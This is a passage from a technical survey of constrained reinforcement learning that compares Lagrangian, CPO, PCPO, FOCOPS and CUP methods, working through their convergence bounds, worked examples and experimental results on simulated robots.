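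In a small experiment, Ding and colleagues compared their two methods with NPG-PD and PID control. The final policy from NPG-PD broke the limit, while the final policies from their own methods met it. PID control was steady but earned much less reward. All the methods used the same step size, so the PID controller may have been poorly tuned.

Another way to break ties is the augmented Lagrangian, which subtracts a quadratic penalty. In the two-road example, every p ties under the ordinary Lagrangian at λ = 6. Subtracting (c/2)(p − 0.2)² makes the right policy, p = 0.2, the only maximum, so the penalty breaks the tie without shifting the solution. Lu, Lin and colleagues alternate between nearly maximising this function over policies and updating the multipliers. They proved that the last policy is within ε of the optimum after about 1/ε⁶ policy gradient evaluations in total, for any number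 of limits. Their proof for the tabular case requires every state to have a nonzero probability of being the starting state, and the bound worsens quickly as the smallest of these probabilities shrinks.

In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (October 2026), Lu and colleagues removed that condition and improved the rate. They returned to regularisation and started from earlier methods that solve the penalised problem almost completely before each multiplier update. With an entropy bonus, the best policy changes smoothly with λ, though sometimes very steeply. On the two roads with τ = 0.01, the best p is 0.2 at λ = 6.014, and lowering λ by 0.01 doubles it to 0.40. The error in the multiplier therefore has to be smaller than τ.

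They prove that one policy step per multiplier update is enough if λ changes slowly and the first policy starts close to the optimum for the first λ. The policy then stays close to the optimum as λ changes. This method takes about 1/ε^3.5 steps. With two policy steps per multiplier update, the exponent falls to 2.75, and with more steps it approaches 2. Once λ has converged, the algorithm holds it fixed and trains the policy that will be deployed.

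### From tables to neural networks

The table gives the number of updates or gradient evaluations needed for an error of ε, leaving out constants and most logarithmic factors.

| Method | Guarantee covers | Updates | Kinds of policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPG-PD | Average | 1/ε² | Tables, log-linear, general smooth |
| Regularised, Ding and colleagues | Last policy | 1/ε⁶ | Tables, log-linear; one limit |
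| Regularised, Müller and colleagues | Last policy | 1/ε¹⁰ | Tables, fixed-length episodes |
| Optimistic, Ding and colleagues | Last policy | log²(1/ε), with a possibly huge constant | Tables |
| ReLOAD | Last policy | No general rate | Tables |
| Augmented Lagrangian | Last policy | 1/ε⁶ | Tables, log-linear |
| Regularised, single policy step, Lu and colleagues | Last policy | 1/ε^3.5 | Tables, log-linear |

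The convergence rates for tabular policies assume that the algorithm knows the exact value of every action. A robot has to estimate these values from experience, so each update may take many episodes, and errors in the estimates limit how accurate the final policy can be.

The extensions to log-linear policies also require features that fit the action values, or the ideal policy updates, very closely. The permitted error is proportional to ε¹⁶ for the augmented Lagrangian, ε⁸ for the regularised method of Ding and colleagues, and ε⁴ for the single-step method. For ε = 0.1, these powers are 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, although the papers measure the error differently. Few sets of hand-chosen features would meet even the loosest of these requirements on a robot with camera images.

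These proofs don't cover deep networks, which learn their features during training. Lu and colleagues leave general function approximation to future work. They also describe a result by Mondal and Aggarwal that covers more general policies at a rate of 1/ε⁴, but it requires a condition on the policy's parameters that fails even for log-linear policies. For continuous actions, Rozada and colleagues proved that the last iterate of a deterministic policy converges, up to approximation error. They assume that the randomness is atomless and that, for each state, the regularised action value is concave in the action. Concavity would usually fail for a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side, because steering left or right is better than driving straight on.

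PPO-Lagrangian with a deep network has no proof that its final policy meets the limit, so designers have to measure that policy's cost over many new episodes. In experiments, methods with proofs have not consistently done better. Lu, Lin and colleagues tested log-linear policies with 60 features on a small grid world with a cliff. Their augmented Lagrangian method reliably reached the optimum, and PPO-Lagrangian did about as well. ReLOAD and the regularised method of Ding and colleagues performed poorly, even though the latter has a proof for log-linear policies. On continuous control tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, a PPO-based version of the augmented Lagrangian method performed about as well as PPO-Lagrangian and CPO.

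Moskovitz and colleagues report better results for optimism with deep networks. Their method, ReLOAD, outperformed strong existing algorithms on control tasks with constraints selected as especially hard for standard methods. These tasks favour a method designed to stop oscillation, so the gains may be smaller where standard methods already converge.

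## Constrained Policy Optimization and conservative policy steps

Conservative methods try to prevent constraint violations, rather than react to them afterwards as multiplier methods do. They estimate the cost of each new policy before the agent runs it, and they keep the policy change small enough that the estimate can't be far wrong. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), developed by Achiam and colleagues, was the first general-purpose algorithm of this kind for neural network policies.

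### Mixing in a little of a new policy

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, sought a safer version of policy iteration, a classical method for MDPs. Policy iteration estimates the value of every action and then switches to the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimate in each state. This switch never lowers the return when the values are exact, but it can lower the return a lot when they are approximate. For example, if the estimated state values are off by up to 1, the greedy policy's return from some states could fall by as much as 198 at γ = 0.99.

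Their remedy, conservative policy iteration, goes only part of the way:

π_new(a|s) = (1 − α)π(a|s) + απ′(a|s)

At each step, the agent follows the new policy π′ with probability α and the old policy π otherwise. Let 𝔸 be the average of the advantage A(s,a) over the states that π visits and the actions that π′ takes there. Let ε be the size of the largest expected advantage, positive or negative, that π′ has in any single state. Kakade and Langford proved that

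J(π_new) − J(π) ≥ α/(1 − γ) × [ 𝔸 − 2αγε/(1 − γ(1 − α)) ]

The first term is the gain predicted from the old policy's data. The second is a penalty for the change in how often the agent visits each state. Until the agent takes its first action from π′, it visits states as often as it would under π, so the prediction can go wrong only after such an action. For small α, the penalty is therefore proportional to α², while the gain is proportional to α. If 𝔸 is positive, a small enough step improves the policy.

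The update that guarantees improvement can be tiny. Suppose returns and advantages are rescaled so that returns lie between 0 and 1, and 𝔸 is 0.1. At γ = 0.99, Kakade and Langford's recommended α is 0.00025, so the agent follows π′ on an average of one time step in 4,000. The guaranteed gain is 0.00125. The algorithm repeats such updates until it can no longer find a policy with a worthwhile advantage, which could take up to 7,200 rounds for a target accuracy of 0.1.

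The guarantee also covers only the return from a chosen set of restart states. These should be widely spread, because an agent that always starts in the same place may rarely visit the states where its policy most needs to improve.

The same argument, with costs in place of rewards, bounds the increase in J_C. But mixing is awkward for neural networks because the designer has to store every network in the mixture, and there can be up to 1,001 of them after a thousand updates.

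### Why old data can mislead

The penalty term comes from the performance-difference identity, the earlier formula for the exact gain from switching policies. The identity also holds for costs, where J_C(π′) − J_C(π) equals 1/(1 − γ) times the average of A_C(s,a) over the states and actions of π′.

The proof is short. Let V_C be the cost values of the old policy, and follow a run of the new one. At each step t, write down

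γᵗ × [ c_t + γV_C(s_{t+1}) − V_C(s_t) ]

and add these terms up. Every V_C term cancels with one from the next step, except −V_C(s₀) at the start. The expected sum is therefore the new policy's cost minus the old policy's cost. But the expected value of each bracket, given the state and action, is the advantage A_C(s_t, a_t). The discount weights sum to 1/(1 − γ), which gives the factor in front.

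The surrogate replaces the states that π′ visits with those that π visits. For example, suppose that the traveller with two forks now reaches a hazard with a cost of 1 by turning right at both. If the probability of turning right at each fork is q and there is no discounting, the expected cost is q². When q rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the surrogate predicts a cost increase of 0.10, while the true increase is 0.11. When q rises from 0.5 to 1, the predicted increase is 0.5 and the true increase is 0.75.

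In this example, the surrogate's error is exactly the square of the change in q. The error arises because turning right more often at the first fork brings more travellers to the second, which the old data can't reflect. The surrogate always underestimates the cost here, which is the more dangerous direction of error.

### A bound for any two policies

Achiam and colleagues derived a bound that doesn't require mixing. They measure the change of policy in a state by the total variation distance,

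TV(s) = ½ × the sum over actions of |π′(a|s) − π(a|s)|,

which is 0.1 at each fork when q goes from 0.5 to 0.6. Let ε_C be the size of the largest expected cost advantage of π′ in any state. The argument has three steps.

1. The surrogate is wrong only because the two policies visit different states. Its error is at most ε_C/(1 − γ) times the total difference between their state frequencies.
2. That difference is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average of TV(s) over the states the old policy visits. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because one different action can change every state that follows.
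3. By Pinsker's inequality, the average of TV(s) is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the average KL divergence between the policies.

If an update keeps the average KL divergence at or below δ and the surrogate cost at or below d, then

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γε_C/(1 − γ)²

Similarly, a trust region update can lower the return by at most √(2δ) × γε/(1 − γ)². This bound helps justify TRPO's limit on the average divergence, which Schulman and colleagues had called a heuristic. The guarantee on reward applies to CPO only when the current policy already meets the cost limit. Leaving the policy unchanged is then a permitted update with a predicted gain of zero, so the best permitted update can't have a negative predicted gain. If the current policy exceeds the cost limit, the update may have to reduce reward to bring the cost back within the limit.

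### How far the guarantee reaches

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the discounted cost could exceed its limit by up to about 1,400 × ε_C under the theorem. If each unsafe step costs 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so for a limit of 1 the theorem gives a tighter bound than this only when ε_C is below about 0.07. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which raises the multiplier to about 5,600.

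ε_C does shrink as the new policy approaches the old one, because a policy's own advantages average to zero in every state. But it is a maximum over all states, including ones that the agent has never visited, so nobody can measure it during training. And since the trust region limits only the average divergence, the policy may change a great deal in a rarely visited state.

Achiam and colleagues describe an update that, when the estimates are exact and the starting policy is feasible, never lowers the return or breaks the cost limit. It adds a penalty proportional to √KL to the surrogate cost and subtracts another from the surrogate reward. But if the policy is 1 below its limit, ε_C is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the KL divergence can be at most about 5 × 10⁻⁷, roughly 20,000 times smaller than the δ of 0.01 they used in practice. They therefore dropped the penalties and kept only the trust region.

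Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, extended the CPO bound to limits on the probability of exceeding a budget. They note that both bounds loosen as γ approaches 1 unless the trust region shrinks. Halving 1 − γ requires a trust-region size δ sixteen times smaller to keep the bounds from loosening. Neither bound accounts for errors in estimating advantages and costs from data.

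The theorem is therefore more useful for justifying the algorithm's design than for certifying safety. It shows which quantity to keep small, but confirming that a particular robot stays within its limit requires measurement.

### One CPO update

CPO looks for the policy with the highest surrogate reward among those that have a surrogate cost of at most d and lie within the trust region. For a network with thousands of parameters, solving this exactly is impractical, so CPO approximates it near the current parameters. Let

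- x be the change in the parameters,
- g and b be the gradients of return and cost,
- c = J_C(π) − d be the current violation, which is negative for a policy with slack,
- H be the matrix of second derivatives of the average KL divergence.

The problem becomes

maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

CPO approximates the reward and cost as linear in the policy change x, but it needs a quadratic approximation for the KL limit because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at x = 0. The permitted changes form an ellipsoid, and the cost limit may cut off a slice of it.

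This problem is convex, so Lagrange multipliers solve it. With λ for the cost limit, as before, and μ for the trust region, the solution is

x = (1/μ) × H⁻¹(g − λb)

The direction is that of a policy gradient on reward minus λ times cost, corrected for the shape of the trust region. For a single cost limit, both multipliers have formulas. Write q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹b and s = bᵀH⁻¹b. When both limits are active,

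μ = √( (q − r²/s) / (2δ − c²/s) )

λ = (r + μc)/s

In the appendix to "Constrained Policy Optimization", Achiam and colleagues omit the ½ from the KL constraint, so their closed-form solution has δ in place of 2δ.

In the formula for λ, r/s is the weight at which a step leaves the cost unchanged. The term μc/s makes the step lower the cost when it is over the limit and lets the cost rise when it is under. This term resembles the proportional term of Stooke and colleagues. Unlike the multiplier methods, CPO needs no integral term, because it computes r/s from the gradients at every update instead of relying on accumulated violations.

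A full round goes as follows.

1. The agent runs its current policy, and the algorithm estimates g, b, c and the trust region from the batch.
2. It computes H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b by the conjugate gradient method. The policy network for a four-legged robot in the experiments had about 4,500 parameters, so H would have some 20 million entries. Conjugate gradients solve Hy = g by successive improvement, using only products of H with a vector, and never need the whole matrix.
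3. It solves for λ and μ and proposes the update x.
4. It checks the proposal with a backtracking line search. If the surrogate cost or the KL divergence, recalculated on the batch without the linear and quadratic approximations, is too high, it shortens the step and tries again.

The line search has a drawback when a policy is already over the limit, because a shorter step removes less of the violation. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) compares CPO with and without the line search. Without it, rewards varied more between runs, especially for a simple point robot, but the policies came within the limit slightly sooner.

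The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CPO as more mathematically structured than PPO-Lagrangian but more complex to implement.

### An example with two parameters

Suppose the policy has two parameters, H is the identity matrix and δ = 0.02, so the trust region is a circle of radius 0.2. The reward gradient is (1, 0) and the cost gradient is (1, 1). Increasing the first parameter raises both reward and cost, while decreasing the second lowers cost without affecting reward.

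With no cost limit, the best step is (0.2, 0), which raises the cost by 0.2. If the policy has a slack of only 0.1, that step exceeds the limit. Here q = 1, r = 1, s = 2 and c = −0.1, so μ is about 3.78, λ is about 0.31 and the update is about (0.182, −0.082). The cost rises by exactly 0.1. The predicted gain in reward is 0.182, compared with 0.2 for the unconstrained step. Shortening the unconstrained step to (0.1, 0) would also stay within the limit, but would gain only 0.1.

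| Current cost | Update | λ | Predicted change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 below the limit | (0.2, 0) | 0 | +0.2 |
| 0.1 below | (0.182, −0.082) | 0.31 | +0.182 |
| At the limit | (0.141, −0.141) | 0.5 | +0.141 |
| 0.2 above | (0, −0.2) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 above | (−0.141, −0.141) | Recovery step | −0.141 |

When the policy's cost is at the limit, the policy moves along the constraint boundary, so reward rises and cost stays the same. A policy whose cost is 0.2 over the limit can still return to it in one step, but the whole step goes into reducing cost.

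The largest cost reduction available within the circle is 0.2 × √2, or about 0.283. A policy that is 0.5 over the limit therefore has no feasible step, and CPO switches to a recovery step that ignores reward and reduces the cost as fast as possible:

x = −√(2δ/s) × H⁻¹b

This gives an update of about (−0.141, −0.141) and leaves the cost about 0.217 over the limit. If the gradients stay the same, the next update is an ordinary one of about (−0.018, −0.199), which brings the cost back to the limit.

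Achiam and colleagues justify this direction by noting that the ordinary update approaches it as the overlap between the trust region and the cost limit shrinks to a point. In the example, the ordinary update turns gradually towards (−0.141, −0.141) as the violation approaches 0.283. Their formula covers only one cost limit, so a designer with more than one has to decide which violation to reduce first. Tangri and Calliess, who limit both the average cost and a bound on its tail, reduce the average first and turn to the tail only when the average can be kept within its limit.

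### Adding a margin to the cost

To allow for approximation errors, Achiam and colleagues also made the constraint stricter than necessary. In place of the cost C, the algorithm limits a larger quantity,

C⁺ = C + Δ, with Δ ≥ 0.

For Δ they used a small neural network's estimate of the probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, 5 for the point robot and 20 for the others. They retrained the network at every update. Since C⁺ is never below C, a policy that keeps the total of C⁺ within the limit also keeps the total of C within it.

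This cost shaping also gives the policy an earlier signal, because the raw cost is zero until the robot enters an unsafe area, whereas Δ rises as the robot approaches one.

The margin Δ added to the cost needs to be scaled to suit the cost limit. Without scaling, a predicted risk of 1% at every step adds about 1.8 to the discounted cost of a 500-step episode at γ = 0.995. That is nine times the limit of 0.2 in one of the tasks in "Constrained Policy Optimization", which may be why the paper multiplies Δ by 0.01 there.

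"Constrained Policy Optimization" tested cost shaping in two tasks with a four-legged robot called an ant. With shaping, the true cost generally stayed closer to the limit, and the margin that shaping added made up for almost all of CPO's approximation error. Without shaping, the policies still nearly met the limit.

### CPO against a learned multiplier

Reward and cost conflict directly in both tasks. Circle is the running task on which fixed penalties worked badly, and each step outside a central strip incurs a cost of 1. The strip extends 2.5 or 3 units either side of the centre, and the circle's radius is 10 or 15, so a full lap always incurs cost. In Gather, the robot receives a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb it touches. Every episode has eight bombs, with two apples for the point robot and eight for the ant. The ant also loses 10 reward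 if it falls over.

| Task | Cost limit | Steps per episode | Steps per update | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 5 | 50–65 | 50,000 | 5 |
| Ant-Circle | 10 | 500 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 10 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 10 |
| Point-Gather | 0.1 | 15 | 50,000 | 5 |
| Ant-Gather | 0.2 | 500 | 100,000 | 10 |

Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with TRPO, which ignores cost, and with a primal-dual method. The primal-dual method took the same kind of trust region step and used the same line search, but it learned λ with the standard update rule. They tried learning rates of 0.001 and 0.01 for λ and reported results for 0.01, which worked better.

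TRPO exceeded the limit in every task, which confirmed that the limits were restrictive. CPO approximately met the limit in all five tasks, and its cost settled almost exactly at the limit in the two point-robot tasks. The primal-dual method usually ended with a policy that met the limit, but its cost was often too high or too low during training. In Ant-Circle, its cost stayed roughly within the limit for about 350 updates, until the ant learned to run. The cost then jumped before λ could adjust. CPO enforced the limits better overall without giving up reward.

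One remedy for the primal-dual method is to start with a large λ. On the point-robot tasks, a starting value of 1,000 kept the policy within the limit but could reduce the return substantially. A large starting value might not have helped the ant, since λ could have fallen to a low level by the time the ant learned to run.

These results are good evidence that recomputing the multiplier at every update helps when the policy changes suddenly, but weaker evidence that CPO is the better algorithm, because the baseline was tried with only two learning rates and lacked the proportional term that Stooke and colleagues later added. Except in Point-Gather, the cost curves also show the shaped cost C⁺, which both algorithms were limiting, rather than the number of unsafe steps.

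The doctoral thesis *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) repeats the experiments but is more cautious than the original paper. It calls the comparison with Lagrangian methods complicated, then moves on to Safety Gym, where CPO's limitations became clear.

### Why CPO still breaks the limit

The surrogate's error would remain even with unlimited data. CPO adds a second error by replacing the surrogate with a linear approximation. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) points out that CPO enforces this simplified constraint exactly, in place of the original one. If the cost curves upwards along the step, the policy exceeds the limit. The line search can detect the linearization error because it recalculates the surrogate, but it can't detect the surrogate's own error because it uses the same data from the old policy.

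When the cost constraint is active, CPO's proposed step puts the estimated cost exactly at the limit d, so sampling error in the estimate can leave the true cost above the limit. If the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, this will happen about half the time.

The size of the noise depends on the task. In Ant-Gather, a batch of 100,000 steps contains about 200 full episodes, so a policy at the limit of 0.2 touches about 40 bombs per batch. If these events are independent, the count typically varies by about 6, or 16%. Episodes are much shorter in Point-Gather, so a batch contains over 3,300 of them, and the same calculation gives a variation of about 5%. This may partly explain why CPO tracked the limit so closely with the point robot.

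Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, report that CPO tends to oscillate around the limit and overshoot it by a wide margin. They attribute this to noisy cost advantages and to the constraint having no influence until the policy is close to the limit. The first row of the two-parameter table illustrates the second cause. With a slack of 0.3, CPO takes the same step as TRPO and uses up two thirds of the slack. A small error in the next cost estimate can then push the policy over the limit.

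The advantages come from learned critics, which may be wrong. In *Reliable Critics*, Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) object that the guarantees for cautious updates, including those of conservative policy iteration and TRPO, assume accurate values for every state and action, which neural networks can't provide. The objection is too strong for conservative policy iteration. Kakade and Langford's guarantee requires the errors to be small only on average over the states the policy visits, and their algorithm checks the advantage of π′ with fresh runs before each update. CPO has no such check and uses the critic's estimates both to choose the step and to accept it.

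Achiam and colleagues ran into a related problem with their advantage estimates, which used a setting between 0 and 1 to weight observed costs far in the future against the critic's predictions. At 1, the estimated cost gradient for the more complex robots was much too large, and the algorithm took unsafe steps. Values of 0.5 and 0.92 both worked well.

Overestimating the cost gradient can make a step less safe when the policy is already over the limit. Suppose the policy in the two-parameter example is 0.2 over and the algorithm estimates the cost gradient as (2, 2) instead of (1, 1). It then chooses a step calculated to reduce the cost by 0.2, but the true reduction is only 0.1.

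The conjugate gradient method adds a further error because it stops before it reaches the exact solution. In *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) say CPO often needs recovery steps because of this error and those from sampling and Taylor approximation. Each recovery step uses a whole batch of experience without trying to improve the reward, and the paper notes that recovery doesn't always succeed.

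All of this assumes that the environment stays the same from one batch to the next. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated running robot under a speed limit while it lost a leg and later got it back. Existing methods generally failed to respect the safety limits and remember earlier skills at the same time. A small KL divergence does not protect against such a change, because even an unchanged policy can have a different cost once the robot has lost a leg.

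## Methods that improve the policy and then project it back

CPO handles reward and cost in a single step, whereas projection methods use two. They first improve reward without regard to cost, then replace the result with the nearest policy whose estimated cost is within the limit. If the estimated cost is already within the limit after the first step, the second step leaves the policy unchanged.

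### Two ways to measure the nearest policy

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* introduced PCPO, which approximates reward, cost and KL divergence in the same way as CPO. In the same notation, the first step is an ordinary TRPO update:

y = √(2δ/q) × H⁻¹g

The estimated violation after this step is c + bᵀy. If it is positive, PCPO moves to the nearest point where the estimate is zero. When "nearest" means the shortest distance between parameter vectors, the update is

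x = y − max(0, (c + bᵀy)/(bᵀb)) × b

and when it means the smallest KL divergence,

x = y − max(0, (c + bᵀy)/(bᵀH⁻¹b)) × H⁻¹b

With several limits, PCPO projects onto each in turn.

In the two-parameter example, H is the identity matrix, so the two formulas agree. The first step always goes to (0.2, 0). If the policy starts 0.1 below the limit, that step overshoots the limit by 0.1, and the projection moves the policy back by (0.05, 0.05).

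| Current cost | Projected update | Predicted change in reward | Same for CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 below the limit | (0.2, 0) | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 0.1 below | (0.15, −0.05) | +0.15 | +0.182 |
| At the limit | (0.1, −0.1) | +0.1 | +0.141 |
| 0.2 above | (0, −0.2) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 above | (−0.15, −0.35) | −0.15 | −0.141, still over the limit |

The projected step gains less because it leaves part of the trust region unused. In the second row its length is 0.158, but the trust region allows 0.2. CPO uses the remaining length to move further along the constraint boundary.

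### Starting above the limit

The last row shows where projection can help. CPO's recovery step stays inside the trust region, so the agent has to collect another batch with a policy that is still over the limit. PCPO's projection can leave the trust region, and it removes the whole estimated violation at once. It also keeps some of the benefit of the reward step, so it loses 0.15 of reward, whereas the shortest route back to the limit, (−0.25, −0.25), would lose 0.25.

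The longer step makes the estimates less reliable. For a feasible starting policy, PCPO with KL projection has the same worst-case bounds as CPO. The proof uses the fact that projecting onto a convex set never moves two points further apart. The current policy already lies in the set and stays where it is, so the projected policy is no further from it than the first step was. For an infeasible starting policy, the bounds still apply, but with δ replaced by

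δ + c²/(2bᵀH⁻¹b)

In the last row of the table this raises δ from 0.02 to 0.0825, which roughly doubles the possible error in reward and cost.

Both theorems assume that PCPO solves the surrogate problem exactly and that the set of feasible policies is convex. The implementation uses a linear estimate of the cost and has no line search to catch errors in it. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) consider a full correction too aggressive when gradients are noisy. They use the parameter-distance correction but aim to remove only part of the violation, 30% in navigation tasks and 85% in running tasks.

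### How the distance affects convergence

The choice of projection distance determines where the policy settles. With KL projection, PCPO stops on the constraint boundary only when g = λb for some λ ≥ 0. This is also the condition for an optimum of the Lagrangian, where no small change to the policy can raise reward without raising cost. With parameter distance, PCPO stops when H⁻¹g = λb, which generally holds at a different point.

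When curvature differs between parameters, the choice of projection can determine whether an update raises or lowers reward. Suppose a policy is exactly at its limit, g = (1, 4), b = (1, 2), and H has ¼ and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With δ = 0.02, KL projection gives an update of about (−0.089, 0.045), which leaves cost unchanged and raises reward by 0.09. Parameter-distance projection gives (0.072, −0.036), which also leaves cost unchanged but lowers reward by 0.07. Reward falls because the reward step accounts for curvature but the parameter-distance projection doesn't.

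*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* gives conditions under which each projection should improve reward. Let η = √(2δ/q), and let M bound how quickly the reward gradient changes. The guarantee for KL projection requires the smallest singular value of H to exceed Mη/2, so it does not apply if some change of parameters hardly affects the policy. The stated conditions for parameter distance are that η is below 2/M and no singular value of H exceeds 1. The example above meets both conditions if reward is linear, yet its reward falls, so this half of the theorem cannot hold as stated.

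In practice H is an estimate, and a poor estimate can make the KL correction inaccurate. This may be why projection by parameter distance kept cost within the limit more reliably in the experiments, while KL projection gave steadier gains in reward. The tests used the Circle and Gather tasks from the CPO experiments and two traffic tasks, in which the agent controlled traffic lights or a fleet of self-driving cars at a bottleneck. Across these tasks, PCPO averaged 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15% more reward than existing methods. At equal reward, its violations were 66 times lower than CPO's on Point-Circle and 15 times lower on Point-Gather.

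These comparisons left out the learned safety margin that had kept CPO's cost close to the limit in the original experiments. The traffic tasks also had a limit of zero, which favours a method that recovers quickly. On a four-legged robot with a speed limit, Belouadah and colleagues found that PCPO earned a reward of 1,729, compared with 3,056 for CPO. Both stayed below the cost limit.

### Fitting a network to the best action probabilities

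First order constrained optimization in policy space (FOCOPS), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead uses projection to get a policy that the network can represent. It first solves the whole constrained update, including the cost limit, over all possible action probabilities rather than the network's parameters. It then finds network parameters that give a policy close to that solution.

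The first problem is easier than it looks. The surrogates for reward and cost are linear in the new action probabilities, and the KL divergence is convex in them, so Lagrange multipliers give an exact answer without CPO's linear and quadratic approximations. With λ for the cost limit and μ for the trust region, each state has its own small problem: maximise the average of A − λA_C, minus μ times the KL divergence from the old policy. Setting the derivative to zero gives

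π\*(a|s) = π(a|s) × exp( (A(s,a) − λA_C(s,a))/μ ) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the old policy chooses equally between a fast action, with a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 3, and a slow action, with −2 and −3. At μ = 1.5, the new probability of the fast action is 0.94 if λ = 0, 0.66 if λ = 0.5 and 0.21 if λ = 1.

The agent can't run π\* directly, because computing Z(s) for a robot with many continuous actions means evaluating a difficult integral. FOCOPS therefore trains the network to minimise its average KL divergence from π\* over the states in the batch. Z(s) doesn't depend on the network's parameters, so it drops out of the gradient:

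∇KL(π_θ‖π\*) = ∇KL(π_θ‖π) − (1/μ) × average over old actions of (∇π_θ/π) × (A − λA_C)

Ordinary gradient steps are enough, with no need to invert H.

If the old policy is feasible, π\* satisfies CPO's bound on cost. But the trained network only approximates π\*, and the implementation doesn't compute the multipliers that the theorem requires. The implementation instead fixes μ in advance and adjusts λ after each batch by the standard rule, with an upper cap. The exact derivative for λ would also include the predicted change in cost from the coming update. Zhang and colleagues set this term to zero, reasoning that the two policies are close, but including it would let λ adjust before a violation. To limit the policy change, FOCOPS drops any state where the KL divergence exceeds δ and stops the update when the average divergence exceeds δ.

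In practice, FOCOPS is a Lagrangian method with a different policy objective from PPO-Lagrangian. Belouadah and colleagues object that projections of this kind do not preserve the optimum of the constrained problem, but this is doubtful for FOCOPS. If the policy and λ both stop changing while λ is between zero and its cap, then g = λb and the cost equals the limit. These are the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum.

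Zhang and colleagues tested FOCOPS on six simulated robots whose cost was their speed, with the limit set at half the speed of an unconstrained agent. Over ten runs per task, FOCOPS earned the most reward on five of the six. On the sixth, TRPO-Lagrangian earned 1,622 against 1,612 for FOCOPS, but exceeded the limit by nearly 9%. FOCOPS exceeded the limit on two robots, by 0.2% and 3%. On Ant-Circle, FOCOPS earned 966 at a cost of 49.9 under a limit of 50, compared with 637 for PPO-Lagrangian and 391 for CPO. On average, removing the cap on λ reduced performance by only 0.3%, and using values of μ other than the best one reduced it by 7.4%.

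### Generalised advantage estimates

The bounds for CPO, PCPO and FOCOPS all assume exact advantages, whereas their implementations estimate them from experience. The usual estimate starts from the critic's one-step error,

e_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

which is positive when a step turns out better than the critic predicted. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds later errors with shrinking weights:

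Â_t = e_t + γκe_{t+1} + (γκ)²e_{t+2} + …

The parameter κ lies between 0 and 1 (most papers write λ). At κ = 0, the estimate relies entirely on the critic's value for the next state. At κ = 1, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the observed discounted rewards minus V(s_t), which is right on average but noisy. Cost advantages work the same way. Suppose the critic fails to predict a collision, so the cost errors over three steps are 0, 0 and 10. With γ = 0.99, the first action's estimated cost advantage is 0 at κ = 0, 8.8 at κ = 0.95 and 9.8 at κ = 1.

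In *CUP*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022) aimed to bound the error of a surrogate built from these estimates. They first released their method as the "Conservative Update Policy" algorithm and stated that its bounds were tighter than CPO's. At κ = 0, the bounds were tighter by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

A tighter bound would make the surrogate more reliable at a given distance from the old policy. Because the worst-case violation grows with √δ, a bound 100 times tighter would allow a δ 10,000 times larger for the same violation. But the factor of 100 that such a bound leaves out is necessary. Suppose a car under the new policy has a 0.0001 probability per step of driving into a ditch and can't get out. At γ = 0.99, it spends about 1% of its discounted time in the ditch, which is a hundred times the change in action probabilities.

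The final version, *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022), kept the initials but changed the name and the bounds. Let γ̃ = γ(1 − κ)/(1 − γκ), and let S be the number of states. The new bound on the increase in cost is

1/(1 − γ̃) × average of [ Â_C + 2Kε_C × TV(s) ], with K = γ̃(γκ(S − 1) + 1)/(1 − γ)

where TV(s) is the total variation distance between the two policies and ε_C is now the largest average size of the critic's one-step cost error. At κ = 0, this matches CPO's bound. At κ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier on ε_C is smaller than at κ = 0 only with about 20 states or fewer, and with 1,000 states it is 47 times larger. For a robot with continuous states it is infinite. The final bound therefore extends the theory to GAE in finite problems but gives a robot designer no usable number.

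### CUP's projection and its learned multiplier

CUP uses the bounds as a template for its two steps:

1. It maximises the reward surrogate minus α√KL, where KL is the average divergence from the old policy.
2. It finds the policy closest to the result for which the surrogate cost plus β√KL is at most d.

The β term is a margin for the surrogate's error, like the one dropped from CPO. CUP keeps the β term but tunes α and β as hyperparameters.

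The accompanying theorem allows a violation proportional to β, which would mean that removing the margin also removes the violation. The example of the traveller with two forks and a hazard shows that this can't be right in general. Raising the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a surrogate cost of 0.35 but a true cost of 0.36. With a limit of 0.35 and β = 0, the second step would accept this policy. The margin keeps the true cost within the limit only if β is large enough to cover the surrogate's error.

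The implementation also doesn't solve the projection exactly. Yang and colleagues take gradient steps to reduce the sum of the KL divergence from the first step's policy and λ times the estimated violation, and they learn λ alongside the policy. With their experiments, they give the standard rule for updating λ, which uses measured cost. If recent policies have stayed within the limit, λ can be zero, and the second step then doesn't penalise cost, even if the first step has just pushed cost over the limit.

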